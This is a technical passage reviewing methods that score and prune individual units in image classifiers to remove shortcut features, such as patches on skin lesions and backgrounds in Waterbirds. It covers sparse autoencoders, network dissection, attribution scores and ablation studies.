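*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) used a correlation ranking to remove shortcuts from the penultimate layer, but ranked the hidden units of a sparse autoencoder trained on the layer's activations instead of the layer's own units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input through a wide hidden layer. A penalty keeps most hidden units near zero on any given image, in the hope that each unit will represent a single feature. The team computed the Pearson correlation between each hidden unit and the presence of the artifact, and set the 1% of hidden units with the highest correlations to zero. They then passed the autoencoder's reconstruction to the original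 head, which they did not retrain.

They tested the method on ISIC and Waterbirds with ResNet50 and AlexNet, an older network with fewer layers. The main condition used equal numbers of labelled images from all four groups. The second used labelled images from only one class, which was benign lesions for ISIC. (For Waterbirds, the class is waterbirds in the paper's methods section but landbirds in its results.) Both conditions avoid class confounding, the first by balancing the groups and the second by holding the class fixed. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 labelled images per group. Its last column shows results for deep feature reweighting, a rival method that retrains the head on the labelled images.

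| Dataset and network | Original classifier | Muted, labels from all four groups | Muted, labels from one class | Retrained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 74.3% | 20.6% |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 51.6% | 47.0% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 81.8% | 78.4% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 45.6% | 58.4% |

Average accuracy over the groups also rose in all four cases, such as from 71.6% to 83.0% for ResNet50 on ISIC. Labels from one class worked about as well as labels from all four groups, which is useful for ISIC because almost no malignant lesions have patches. Muting's advantage over retraining mostly disappeared with more labels. With 200 labels per group, the two were within two points of each other for ResNet50 on both datasets, and retraining was about seven points better for AlexNet on both.

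The differences of a point or two in the table mean little because each test group had only 100 images, which gives an accuracy of 75% a standard error of about four points. Most of the malignant lesions with patches must also be edited images, because the validation and test sets need 300 of them, and Ahsan and colleagues say that 0.5% of malignant images have patches, which would be around a dozen.

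As the team muted more hidden units in the Waterbirds ResNet50, accuracy rose sharply and then stayed level until they had muted over 70% of them. They take this as evidence of a stable separation between shortcut and core features, and conclude that users need not tune the cut-off. Part of the plateau could instead come from hidden units that are almost always inactive, since muting those changes nothing, however they are ranked. Muting the same number of randomly chosen hidden units would help distinguish the two explanations, but the team does not report this comparison.

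The results also cannot show how well correlation would select the network's own (native) units, because zeroing one of the autoencoder's hidden units subtracts a whole pattern of activation from the layer, which can change many native units at once. Ahsan and colleagues chose the autoencoder because they believe native units mix artifact and core features, so muting them directly would reduce performance catastrophically. The paper reports no test of this claim.

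### Using the classifier's mistakes instead of artifact labels

*NeuronTune* does zero native units, and it finds them without any artifact labels. For each class, it compares a unit's activation on images that the classifier gets wrong with its activation on images that it gets right. The score of unit $i$ for class $y$ is

$$\delta_i^y = \text{median}(\text{wrong}) - \text{median}(\text{right}) ,$$

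where both medians are over images whose true class is $y$. The method flags a unit if its score is above zero for any class.

In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds that a biased classifier gets wrong are on land, so a unit that detects land is more active on the errors and has a positive score for the waterbird class. A unit that detects water has a negative score for that class but a positive score for landbirds, since the misclassified landbirds are mostly on water. Scoring both classes therefore identifies both background detectors.

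The method replaces the artifact label with an error label, but errors can have causes other than the artifact. Some waterbirds may be misclassified because they look like landbirds, and a unit that detects a genuine landbird feature would then also have a positive score. The score also leaves out the unit's head weight. In the simplified linear model that the paper analyses, the score depends on how strongly the unit encodes the artifact, not on how much the head relies on the unit.

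After zeroing the flagged units, the method retrains the head on training images balanced by class. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.6% to 92.2%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 94.4%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where hair colour is the label and gender is the artifact, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 83.1%. Retraining the head without zeroing any units gave 82.7% on Waterbirds and 53.9% on CelebA, so zeroing accounts for about half of the gain on Waterbirds and most of it on CelebA. No comparison zeroed an equal number of random units, so the results don't show how much the choice of units matters. They do show that zeroing native units need not severely reduce accuracy if the head is retrained afterwards.

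When the researchers used the training images to find units to prune, worst-group accuracy was only 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.5% on CelebA. They suggest that the network may have memorised those images, so its mistakes on new images are more informative. They also tried weakening the flagged units instead of zeroing them. In a version of the CelebA experiment that used half of the validation images to retrain the head, zeroing the units gave 87.3%, multiplying their activations by 0.2 gave 71.5%, and leaving them unchanged gave 73.0%. A retrained head can compensate for weakened units by increasing its weights on them, but it can't recover anything from a unit fixed at zero.

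### Whether units that respond are units the classifier uses

The main objection to activation contrast is that a unit can respond strongly to an artifact without affecting the output. Most of the evidence comes from research on class selectivity, which asks how strongly a unit prefers one class. Morcos and colleagues defined it as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}} ,$$

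where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on its preferred class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its mean on all the others. This is an activation contrast with a class in place of the artifact, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

They then ablated units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting rise in loss. The rank correlation was 0.095 in a network trained on handwritten digits and −0.428 in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, ablating highly selective units did no more damage than ablating unselective ones. The results were similar when they replaced selectivity with mutual information, which is also high for units that carry information about several classes.

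Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They ablated a unit that responds to beds in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Ablating any one of more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer caused a drop of over 10% on at least one class. More selective units tended to cause larger drops on their worst-affected class. Using selectivity alone, the team also correctly predicted which of the 365 classes would lose the most accuracy for 38% of units in networks not used to fit the predictor.

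This supports using activation differences if importance is measured specifically enough. For shortcut removal, that means measuring how much the shortcut causally depends on a unit. A patch detector might have almost no effect on overall accuracy and still carry much of the shortcut. But Zhou and colleagues measured class selectivity and class accuracy, so their result applies to artifacts only by analogy.

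In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) ranked units in fully connected networks by mutual information with the class and by a version of class selectivity, then ablated them cumulatively. When they ranked units from all layers together, neither measure reliably indicated importance, and ablating the units with the least mutual information did more harm than ablating random units. Within single layers, the high-scoring units were generally the important ones.

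The two results are compatible because deeper layers tend to have both higher scores and more redundancy. Pruning the lowest-scoring units across all layers therefore removes mostly early units, which later layers depend on, and keeps high-scoring later units, many of which have substitutes. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined, so scores should be compared only within a layer.

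It is less clear that this reply applies to the networks in shortcut research. Amjad and colleagues found only a weak within-layer relationship in networks trained with batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales activations during training and is used in ResNets. Morcos and colleagues also analysed their batch-normalised convolutional networks layer by layer, and found a negative relationship in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network and none in the later ones.

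Artifacts are features, not classes, and Morcos and colleagues note that they did not measure selectivity for features. The nearest evidence is a study by Ukita, described in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), which found that ablating units selective for edge orientation hurt accuracy more than ablating less selective ones. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a different test, in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training and found that networks could perform well without it. However, a network trained without that penalty may still rely on its selective units.

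*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) compared three ways of ranking the 768 units in a layer of a multilingual language model by their link to grammatical attributes such as tense and gender. One ranking used absolute differences in mean activation, and the other two came from trained classifiers. The difference in means was usually the worst at finding units from which a new classifier could read the attribute, but usually the best at finding units that changed the attribute in the model's output when altered. For Spanish gender, shifting the top 50 units in one layer towards their typical values for the other gender changed 49% of the predicted words. In 37% of all cases, the new word differed from the original only in gender.

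This result answers the objection less well than it seems to, because the test favours the ranking that won. The researchers shifted each unit in proportion to its difference in means, so they moved the units at the top of this ranking furthest. When they set the same 50 units to zero instead, only 1% of predictions changed, and none changed in gender alone. In most cases they could zero 200 to 400 of the 768 units without affecting the output. Zeroing showed no clear difference between the three rankings, and in some cases it worked better from the bottom of a ranking than from the top. Pruning also sets units to zero, so the zeroing results are more relevant to choosing what to prune, although they come from a language model and not an image classifier.

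## Scoring units by overlap between activation maps and artifact masks

An activation contrast measures how much more active a unit is when an image contains an artifact, but not where in the image the unit is active. A convolutional unit has an activation map, so a researcher with a mask of the artifact can check whether the map and the mask overlap. The standard way to do this is network dissection, which Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) describe in full in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They wanted to name units rather than prune them, so they assembled Broden, an image collection with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes.

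### The algorithm

The first step is to run every image through the network and save the activation map of each unit $k$. This requires no training and no gradients. The second step is to give each unit a threshold $T_k$, set so that the unit exceeds it at 0.5% of all positions in all images. The maps are smaller than the images, so the third step enlarges them to image resolution by bilinear interpolation, which fills in new pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours. Marking every pixel where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$ gives a binary map $M_k(x)$ for image $x$. If $L_c(x)$ is the mask of concept $c$, the unit's dissection score is the intersection over union (IoU),

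$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|} .$$

The numerator counts pixels in both the binary map and the mask, and the denominator counts pixels in at least one of them. Both counts run over the whole dataset before the division, so activity in an image without the concept lowers the score. Zhou and colleagues call a unit a detector if its score exceeds 0.04 and label it with its best-scoring concept.

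A unit with little overlap can still be a good detector, so a cut-off of 0.04 is not necessarily too low. Bau and colleagues (2020) found an airplane unit with a score of only 0.09. Its peak activation alone separated airplanes from other objects in a different image collection with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%.

### One artifact instead of 1,197 concepts

To search for an artifact, the researcher replaces the concept masks with masks of that artifact. Clean images get an empty mask but stay in the sums, so a unit that fires on them gets a lower score. Each unit in the layer then has one score, and the researcher ranks the units by it.

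A general concept set may have no label for the artifact. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) applied the algorithm to a network that generates pictures of living rooms. One unit consistently fired on white letterbox bars at the top and bottom of the image, but it got no confident label because the model that supplied the masks had no category for them. General concepts are still worth scoring alongside the artifact. If a unit has an overlap of 0.10 with the patches and 0.25 with the colour blue, it is probably a colour detector, and the classifier may need it to recognise lesions.

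In a small example with 100 skin images and a layer with 14-by-14 maps, we can count map positions instead of pixels. There are 19,600 positions, so each unit exceeds its threshold at 98 of them. Twenty of the images contain a patch that covers 10 positions each, so the masks cover 200 positions in total.

| Hypothetical unit | Active positions inside the mask | Union | Dissection score |
|---|---|---|---|
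| Fires on patches | 80 | 218 | 0.37 |
| Fires on patches and on similar colours elsewhere | 30 | 268 | 0.11 |
| Fires on the lesions beside patches | 4 | 294 | 0.01 |

The third unit could be the detector of obviously benign lesions. Activation contrast needs paired images to distinguish this unit from an artifact detector, but the mask can do so with ordinary images because the unit fires outside the artifact.

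Where a unit is active on the map only roughly indicates which part of the image caused the activity. Each position in the last convolutional layer of VGG16 depends on a region 196 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image. A unit can therefore be active at the patch because of the lesion next to it, which is one reason to use scores built from attribution heatmaps instead.

### Artifact size and map resolution

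The fixed threshold limits how high a score can be. Each unit marks roughly 0.5% of all pixels, whatever the size of the artifact. If the artifact covers a share $m$ of all pixels in the dataset, the highest possible score is about

$$\frac{\min(0.005,\, m)}{\max(0.005,\, m)} .$$

In the example above, the mask covers about 1% of positions, so a perfect patch detector would score 0.49. No unit can reach the conventional cut-off of 0.04 if the artifact covers more than 12.5% of all pixels or less than 0.02%. A watermark that fills 1% of the picture in one image out of a hundred covers only 0.01% of all pixels, which is too little. In Waterbirds, the artifact covers too much. If the background fills 80% of each picture, water covers about a fifth of all pixels in the training set, and a perfect water detector scores about 0.025. The maximum possible score is the same for every unit, so it makes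 the cut-off useless for such artifacts but doesn't by itself change the ranking.

Low resolution also reduces IoU for small artifacts. The last layer of ResNet-50 has 7-by-7 maps for a 224-pixel image, so each position covers 32 by 32 pixels. A unit that fires only at the right position marks roughly 1,024 pixels, so its IoU with a 16-by-16-pixel watermark is at most 256/1,024, or 0.25. Zhou and colleagues also warn that enlarged maps may be misaligned by a few pixels. Shifting a 16-pixel square by 4 pixels in both directions reduces its IoU with the original from 1 to 0.39. Earlier layers have finer maps, but their units tend to detect simpler patterns such as colours and textures.

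### One threshold for all units

Using the top 0.5% of activations for every unit scores each unit only on its strongest responses. Suppose a unit outputs 10 on some lesions and 4 on patches. If lesions account for its top 0.5%, its score for patches is close to zero, even though patches also activate it and may change the diagnosis through it. This could easily happen with mixed units, which respond to both patches and lesions.

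A looser threshold would include the weaker responses, but it also changes what the units appear to detect. Zhou and colleagues examined two units that matched paintings and horses at the usual threshold, and found that both matched the colour brown best when the threshold was loosened. If a unit's activation is zero at more than 99.5% of positions, its threshold is zero. The researcher must then count only activations strictly above zero, or the whole dataset is marked as active.

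*GAN Dissection* replaces the fixed percentage with a separate threshold for each pair of unit and concept. It chooses the threshold that makes the unit's activity most informative about whether a pixel belongs to the concept, measured by mutual information divided by joint entropy. Bau and colleagues chose these thresholds on separate images to avoid inflating the scores. For a large artifact such as a background, this method also removes the limit imposed by marking only 0.5% of pixels.

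### Edges, and artifacts with no location

A unit can respond to an artifact and nothing else, yet overlap poorly with its mask. Pahde and colleagues found this kind of mismatch with a black microscope border they had added to skin images. They traced learned directions back to the pixels, converted the heatmaps into binary masks and compared these with the true masks. The IoU was consistently low across layers of VGG16 and ResNet50, because the models used the edge of the circle rather than the whole black area. Their measurements concern directions and relevance heatmaps, but activation maps of single units should have the same problem if the units detect edges.

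A unit that detects only part of an artifact can have a low IoU. Suppose the circular view has a radius of 100 pixels in a 224-pixel image, and a unit fires on a band 8 pixels wide centred on the edge. The band contains about 5,000 pixels, half of them in the black area outside the circle, which has about 18,800. The IoU with a mask of the black area is 0.12, even though the unit never fires without the artifact. A mask drawn around the edge would give a much higher score, but the researcher would have to know in advance which part of the artifact the network detects.

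Some artifacts have no specific location to mask. Pahde and colleagues brightened some chest X-rays and treated the change as impossible to localise, so they left this artifact out of the experiments that needed masks. A researcher could mark the entire image as the artifact, but then every active pixel in a brightened image would count as inside the mask. The score would measure only whether the unit fires more in brightened images than in others, which an activation contrast already measures without a mask.

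### Ablating units in a scene classifier

A high score does not show that the classifier uses the unit. Bau and colleagues combined dissection with ablation in a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scenes. They measured how well the network distinguished each kind of scene from all the others (chance is 50%). The intact network scored 81.4% on ski resorts. Removing the four most important of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer lowered this to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all 365 classes hardly changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they kept only those 20 units in the layer, the network still scored 77.7% on ski resorts.

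The same happened across classes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6%. A small set of units can therefore provide nearly all of the evidence for one class, which is encouraging for pruning shortcuts.

However, Bau and colleagues first picked the units whose individual removal did the most damage and then used dissection to find out what they detected, which is the reverse of selecting units by mask. The top four units for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The result shows that important units often have recognisable labels, but not that choosing units by label would find the important ones. The team also found that units important to many classes had higher dissection scores than units important to one class or none. This is partly a problem for pruning, because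 a unit that matches the artifact well may also serve several classes.

### Matching an object and causing it

*GAN Dissection* directly compared the two ways of choosing units, though in a generator, which turns random numbers into pictures. In a classifier, the object in the image activates the unit, but in a generator the unit is active before the picture exists. If a generator unit's activation map matches the trees in a picture, the unit either helps draw them or is only active in the same places.

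To tell these apart, Bau and colleagues forced a set of units $U$ on to get one picture, $x_i$, and off to get another, $x_a$. They then used a segmentation model $s_c$ to measure how much of each picture showed the object $c$. The average causal effect is

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)] .$$

Testing every possible set of units was impractical, so GAN Dissection gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1 and optimised the weights for the largest effect, with a penalty to keep them small. The starting weights were proportional to the units' IoU scores. In a generator of church pictures, ablating units in order of their optimised weights removed trees more effectively than ablating them in order of IoU.

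Choosing by IoU alone still worked fairly well. In the 2020 work, Bau and colleagues took a generator of church pictures and ablated the 20 units that best matched trees, which removed 53.3% of tree pixels over 10,000 pictures. Buildings remained, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Some other objects were harder to remove, even with units chosen for their causal effect. In *GAN Dissection*, ablating 20 such units erased most people, curtains and windows from pictures of conference rooms, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser.

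The same project also removed visual glitches from generated pictures without using masks. A person looked at the ten pictures that activated each unit most and flagged 20 of 512 units, which took about ten minutes. Ablating those units reduced a standard measure of how far the generated pictures are from real photographs from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17, so the improvement came from the choice of units.

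### The "fishing" units

Labels can also be a very poor guide to what ablation will do. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, labelled the units of a ResNet-50 trained on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images showing ten types of land cover. The most common label in the last block was "fishing", given to 41.65% of units, or about 850 of 2,048. Pruning all of them left accuracy on each class unchanged to two decimal places, with an average of 95.26%. Pruning the 29.74% of units labelled "pink" or "purple" reduced the average to 24.33%. Accuracy fell to zero on six classes, including forest and residential areas, but only from 95.00% to 88.33% on annual crops.

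These labels came from Bai and colleagues' method, in which one model captions the images and image crops that most activate a unit. A language model summarises the captions into candidate labels. An image generator then draws examples of each candidate, and the method picks a label partly by how strongly the unit responds to them. The method uses no masks and never measures overlap with a labelled region, so the result does not test dissection scores.

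One reading is that the network doesn't use about 850 of its units. They may never be active on satellite images, or their contributions may be too small to change a prediction. The images used for labelling also included everyday photographs from ImageNet and Broden, so a unit could be labelled "fishing" based on a kind of photograph the network never has to classify.

The labels may instead be wrong, since it would be odd for two-fifths of a layer in a land-cover classifier to represent fishing. Bai and colleagues show failures in which a unit with no clear meaning gets a generic label such as "patterned items".

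Both readings could be true. If hundreds of units output zero on every image, their "most activating" images are arbitrary and may be the same for all of them, which would produce hundreds of identical labels. This is a guess, but it is easy to check by counting how often the units are active on satellite images and on the rest. Ablation alone can't settle it, because pruning a unit that always outputs zero changes nothing, whatever its label.

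The result for pink and purple is also hard to interpret. Bai and colleagues describe the colours as spuriously correlated with the classes, but colour may be legitimate evidence of land cover, and losing a core feature would lower accuracy too. If the "fishing" units do nothing, the pink and purple ones make up about half of the rest, and removing half of a layer's working units could ruin a classifier regardless of what they detect. The comparison needs a random set of active units of the same size. Bai and colleagues did include a random control for a different land-cover network. With the final classifier unchanged, pruning about half of the units in one layer at random lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 49.5%, while pruning a similar number whose labels matched no other unit's lowered it to 56.0%.

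### Overlap and functional role

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or altering the unit removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. Network dissection tests only the first condition. Freiesleben also finds the evidence for that condition weak, because the best examples overlap with their concepts by only about 30%, the 0.04 cut-off is unexplained, and up to 37 units in one ResNet match "airplane".

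The method itself causes some of the low overlap. With the usual threshold, a perfect detector of an object that covers 2% of all pixels can reach an IoU of only about 0.25. Masks made by a segmentation model add further errors. The model that Bau and colleagues used in 2020 had an average IoU of 23.4% with human labels for objects.

The objection about functional role is more serious, but ablation can test that role. Freiesleben accepts this in principle and calls *GAN Dissection* a strong step in the right direction, but is unimpressed by the ablation results for classifiers, where removing a single unit usually lowers a class's accuracy only slightly. Freiesleben predicts, without an experiment, that removing all 37 airplane units would also do only minor harm. The ski resort result gives some reason to doubt this, because removing 20 units there did far more damage than removing four.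 But those 20 were chosen for their importance, so the result can't show what removing 37 units chosen by overlap would do.

The best evidence on overlap as a predictor comes from the 2018 ablation study by Zhou and colleagues. In their AlexNet, ablating units with higher dissection scores tended to cause larger losses on the worst-affected class, but the relationship was weaker than for class selectivity. Using a unit's scores on all concepts, the team correctly predicted the worst-affected class for 38.7% of units, about the same share as with selectivity. Overlap therefore gives some information about how the network uses a unit, at least for classes.

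A unit is suitable for pruning if ablating it reduces the artifact effect without ruining accuracy on clean images, even if the unit doesn't represent the artifact in Freiesleben's full sense. The direct test would be to rank a classifier's units by their overlap with an artifact mask and draw a removal curve, but none of the classifier experiments described here included this test.

Low scores don't prove that a classifier ignores the artifact, either. In the 2017 work, Zhou and colleagues replaced the 256 units of an AlexNet layer with random mixtures of them, and the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. The mixing is reversible, so if the next layer undoes it, the predictions stay exactly the same. A network can therefore depend heavily on an artifact even if no single unit overlaps with the artifact's mask.

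## Scoring units by how much of their input attribution falls on the artifact

An activation map only roughly locates the pixels that caused a unit's activity. Attribution methods trace the unit's activation on an image back to the input and score each pixel by how much it contributed. The scores form a heatmap, and a researcher who has a mask of the artifact can measure how much of the heatmap falls inside the mask.

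The resulting masked attribution score measures whether the artifact's pixels drive the unit. It leaves out everything that happens after the unit, including the head weight, so a unit can have the highest possible score yet have no effect on the prediction.

### Foreground minus background

Darbinyan and colleagues made their heatmaps with integrated gradients. This method starts from a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, and moves in small steps to the real image $x$. At each step it computes the gradient of the unit's activation $F_i$ with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the activation changes as that pixel changes. The attribution of pixel $p$ is its average gradient along the path, multiplied by the pixel's total change:

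$$a_i(p) = (x_p - x'_p)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_i\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_p}\,dt .$$

The pixel attributions add up to $F_i(x) - F_i(x')$. A pixel that is the same in the input image and the baseline gets zero, so with a black baseline the method attributes nothing to a black artifact, such as a microscope border.

The score compares the heatmap with a mask $m$ that equals 1 on the bird and 0 on the background:

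$$s_i(x) = \frac{\sum_p m_p\,|a_i(p)|}{\sum_p m_p} - \frac{\sum_p (1-m_p)\,|a_i(p)|}{\sum_p (1-m_p)} .$$

For each image, the unit's score is the average absolute attribution of the bird pixels minus that of the background pixels. The unit's final score is the mean of these differences over the training images. Because both terms are averages over pixels, a heatmap spread evenly over the image scores zero whatever the size of the bird.

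Darbinyan and colleagues call this quantity "spuriousness", which is misleading because a high value marks a unit driven by the bird. Removing background units means removing those with the lowest scores.

A unit's score also depends on the scale of its attributions. Suppose the bird covers 0.2 of the image's area and the background covers 0.8. One unit has a total absolute attribution of 10, with 30% of it on the bird, so it scores $3/0.2 - 7/0.8 = 6.25$. Another has a total of 1, with 90% on the bird, and scores $0.9/0.2 - 0.1/0.8 = 4.375$. The first unit ranks higher even though 70% of its attribution lies on the background.

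*DiG-IN* (2023) divides each heatmap by its sum to remove the effect of scale, then measures the share that falls outside the object. In a small test, this share was closer to 1 for four background units and closer to 0 for four object units. The test images came from a generator steered to activate each unit. This steering tends to add backgrounds that the unit responds to, which raises the share even for object units.

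Integrated gradients is slow when there are many units and images to score. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) timed 13 attribution methods on eight networks, and integrated gradients took an average of 0.48 seconds per heatmap. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 units in its penultimate layer and Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, so scoring every unit on every image would take 9.8 million heatmaps, or about 55 days at that speed. A sample of the images would usually be enough to rank the units.

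### Training new heads on the bird-focused units

Darbinyan and colleagues scored the units of three networks that had been trained on general photographs and never on Waterbirds. A unit here is one coordinate of the final representation. ResNet-50 and the larger RegNetY are convolutional networks. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square tiles and represents each tile by a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each token draw information from all the others. Many vision transformers also have a class token, which doesn't correspond to any tile and collects information for the prediction.

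For each network, the team trained a linear head on the biased Waterbirds training set, first with all the units and then with only the $N$ most bird-focused ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with $N$ in brackets. The last column is an estimate of the best accuracy a head could reach with all the units. To get it, the team trained heads on test images, in which each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, and scored them on held-out test images.

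| Network | All units | Most bird-focused units | Most bird-focused after a random rotation | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 67.7% (100) | 55.8% (300) | 82.9% |
| RegNetY | 83.5% | 88.0% (350) | 85.6% (350) | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 88.5% | 79.8% (100) | 76.6% (100) | 94.6% |

For ResNet-50, selecting units closed about a third of the gap to the upper bound and raised average accuracy from 83.1% to 88.0%. The exact cut-off was not critical, since selecting anywhere from 50 to about 260 units beat using the full set. Using fewer inputs does not by itself explain the gain, because compressing the layer to its 20 main directions of variation, without using the masks, lowered worst-group accuracy to 51.3%.

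These experiments are feature selection, because every figure comes from a newly trained head. Pruning a fixed classifier is a harder test, because deleting 1,948 of the 2,048 terms from an existing score would leave 100 weights that the head had learned in combination with the others, plus a bias that no longer suits them. Training a new head refits the weights and the bias. The ResNet-50 result shows that low-scoring units carry background information that a head will use if it is trained on them, but the experiment did not address how much an already trained head relies on those units.

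### The random-rotation control

Selecting units only makes sense if the network keeps the artifact and the core features in different units. To test this, a researcher can multiply the layer's output $z$ by a random rotation matrix $Q$. No information is lost, because a head with weights $Qw$ on the rotated layer gives the same scores as a head with weights $w$ on the original:

$$(Qw)\cdot(Qz) = w \cdot z .$$

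A rotation changes how the information is divided among the coordinates. Suppose one unit carries a water signal $b$ and another a bird signal $f$. Rotating by 45 degrees turns them into $(b+f)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(b-f)/\sqrt{2}$. Both new coordinates depend equally on the water and the bird, so dropping either one loses half of each signal. If selection works as well after a random rotation as before it, the original units had no special role.

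*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced this control to test the then-common view that single units are no more meaningful than random mixtures of units. The number of matched concepts fell sharply after rotation, which was evidence against that view, at least for AlexNet.

Darbinyan and colleagues rotated each network's representation, recalculated the scores and selected again. The rotated coordinates did clearly worse at every cut-off up to about 250 for ResNet-50 and about 150 for RegNetY. At 350 coordinates, the difference for RegNetY was only 2.4 points, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.1. So both networks separate birds from backgrounds along their own units to some extent.

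The result was different for DINOv2, where keeping only the 100 most bird-focused units lowered worst-group accuracy by almost nine points. Keeping 700 of its nearly 800 units made no difference (88.6%), and the rotated version did about as well (89.2%). The scores also varied less from unit to unit than in ResNet-50, and the team suggests that most DINOv2 units respond to a mix of bird and background.

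A linear autoencoder, trained with labels for both bird and background, divided DINOv2's representation into one part for the label, one for the background and one for everything else. A head trained on the label part alone reached 93.5%, close to the upper bound. A linear transformation can therefore separate the bird from the background in DINOv2, which deleting native units cannot do.

The activation function may explain the difference between the networks. ResNet-50 sets negative values to zero in each unit separately, which gives individual units a special status that mixtures of them lack. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) tested this by removing that step from the outputs of ResNet-50's blocks and retraining the network. Rotation reduced the number of units that matched a concept in the standard network but made no difference in the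 modified one. In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also lacks the step there, rotation increased the number. Vision transformers lack it there as well, so the explanation may extend to DINOv2, but the experiment did not include a transformer.

### The s-score

Le and colleagues measure the share of a unit's heatmap that lies on the artifact. Let $H_k(x)$ be the pixels where the heatmap of unit $k$ exceeds a threshold on image $x$, and $M(x)$ the mask of the artifact. The s-score is the average over $n$ images,

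$$s_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \frac{|H_k(x) \cap M(x)|}{|H_k(x)|} ,$$

where an image with an empty heatmap counts as 0. It runs from 0 to 1, and high values mark units driven by the artifact, the reverse of Darbinyan and colleagues' score.

The heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, which normally explains a class score. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, set out its steps. To explain a unit, the researcher puts the unit's activation $F_k$ in place of the class score. Grad-CAM takes the activation maps $A^j$ of some convolutional layer, weights each map by its average gradient, adds them up and sets negative values to zero:

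$$\alpha_j = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial F_k}{\partial A^j_{uv}}, \qquad L_k = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j A^j\Big) .$$

Here $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the maps, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

In a ResNet, the s-score depends heavily on which layer Grad-CAM is applied to. A penultimate unit is the average of one map in the last convolutional layer, so its gradient is $1/HW$ at every position of that map and zero on all other maps. Grad-CAM therefore returns the unit's own activation map, up to a constant, when applied to that layer. This makes the s-score close to a dissection score, except that it divides by the area of the heatmap instead of the union. Grad-CAM combines many maps and traces the activation further back when applied to an earlier layer. Le and colleagues do not state which layer they used.

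Dividing by the heatmap alone lets a unit score 1 by responding to only a small part of the artifact, such as a corner of a patch. Pahde and colleagues report both this kind of measure and IoU for their learned directions, and point out that only IoU penalises a heatmap for leaving part of the artifact uncovered.

Units that respond to the edge of an artifact can still score too low to be pruned, a problem that Le and colleagues discuss in an appendix. If a unit responds to a band 8 pixels wide centred on the outline of a patch 60 pixels square, just over half of the band lies outside the patch, so the unit's s-score is about 0.47. A cut-off of 0.7 would leave the unit in the network even though it responds only to patches.

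The s-score also does not adjust for the size of the artifact. A heatmap scattered at random has an expected score equal to the share of the image that the mask covers, which is 0.05 for a patch that fills 5% of the image and 0.8 for a background that fills 80%. A score of 0.7 is therefore strong evidence that a unit detects the patch, but on Waterbirds it could mean that the unit depends on the background slightly less than chance would predict.

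Mixed units can score as high as pure patch detectors on patched images, but pruning them removes lesion evidence from images without a patch. A unit that only partly switches from the lesion to the patch may score below the cut-off and continue to pass on the patch's effect.

### Pruning by s-score on ISIC

Le and colleagues pruned every unit with an s-score above 0.7 from their ResNet-18, without retraining, and worst-group accuracy on ISIC rose from 37% to 40%. This means the model classified about 25 more of the 821 malignant test lesions with patches correctly. With a rebalanced head, worst-group accuracy was 51% before pruning and 56% after.

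The network recognised 57% of malignant lesions without a patch, but its accuracy was 20 points lower on those with one. If pruning had cancelled the effect of the patches and changed nothing else, accuracy on patched lesions should have risen to about 57%, but it rose by only 3 points.

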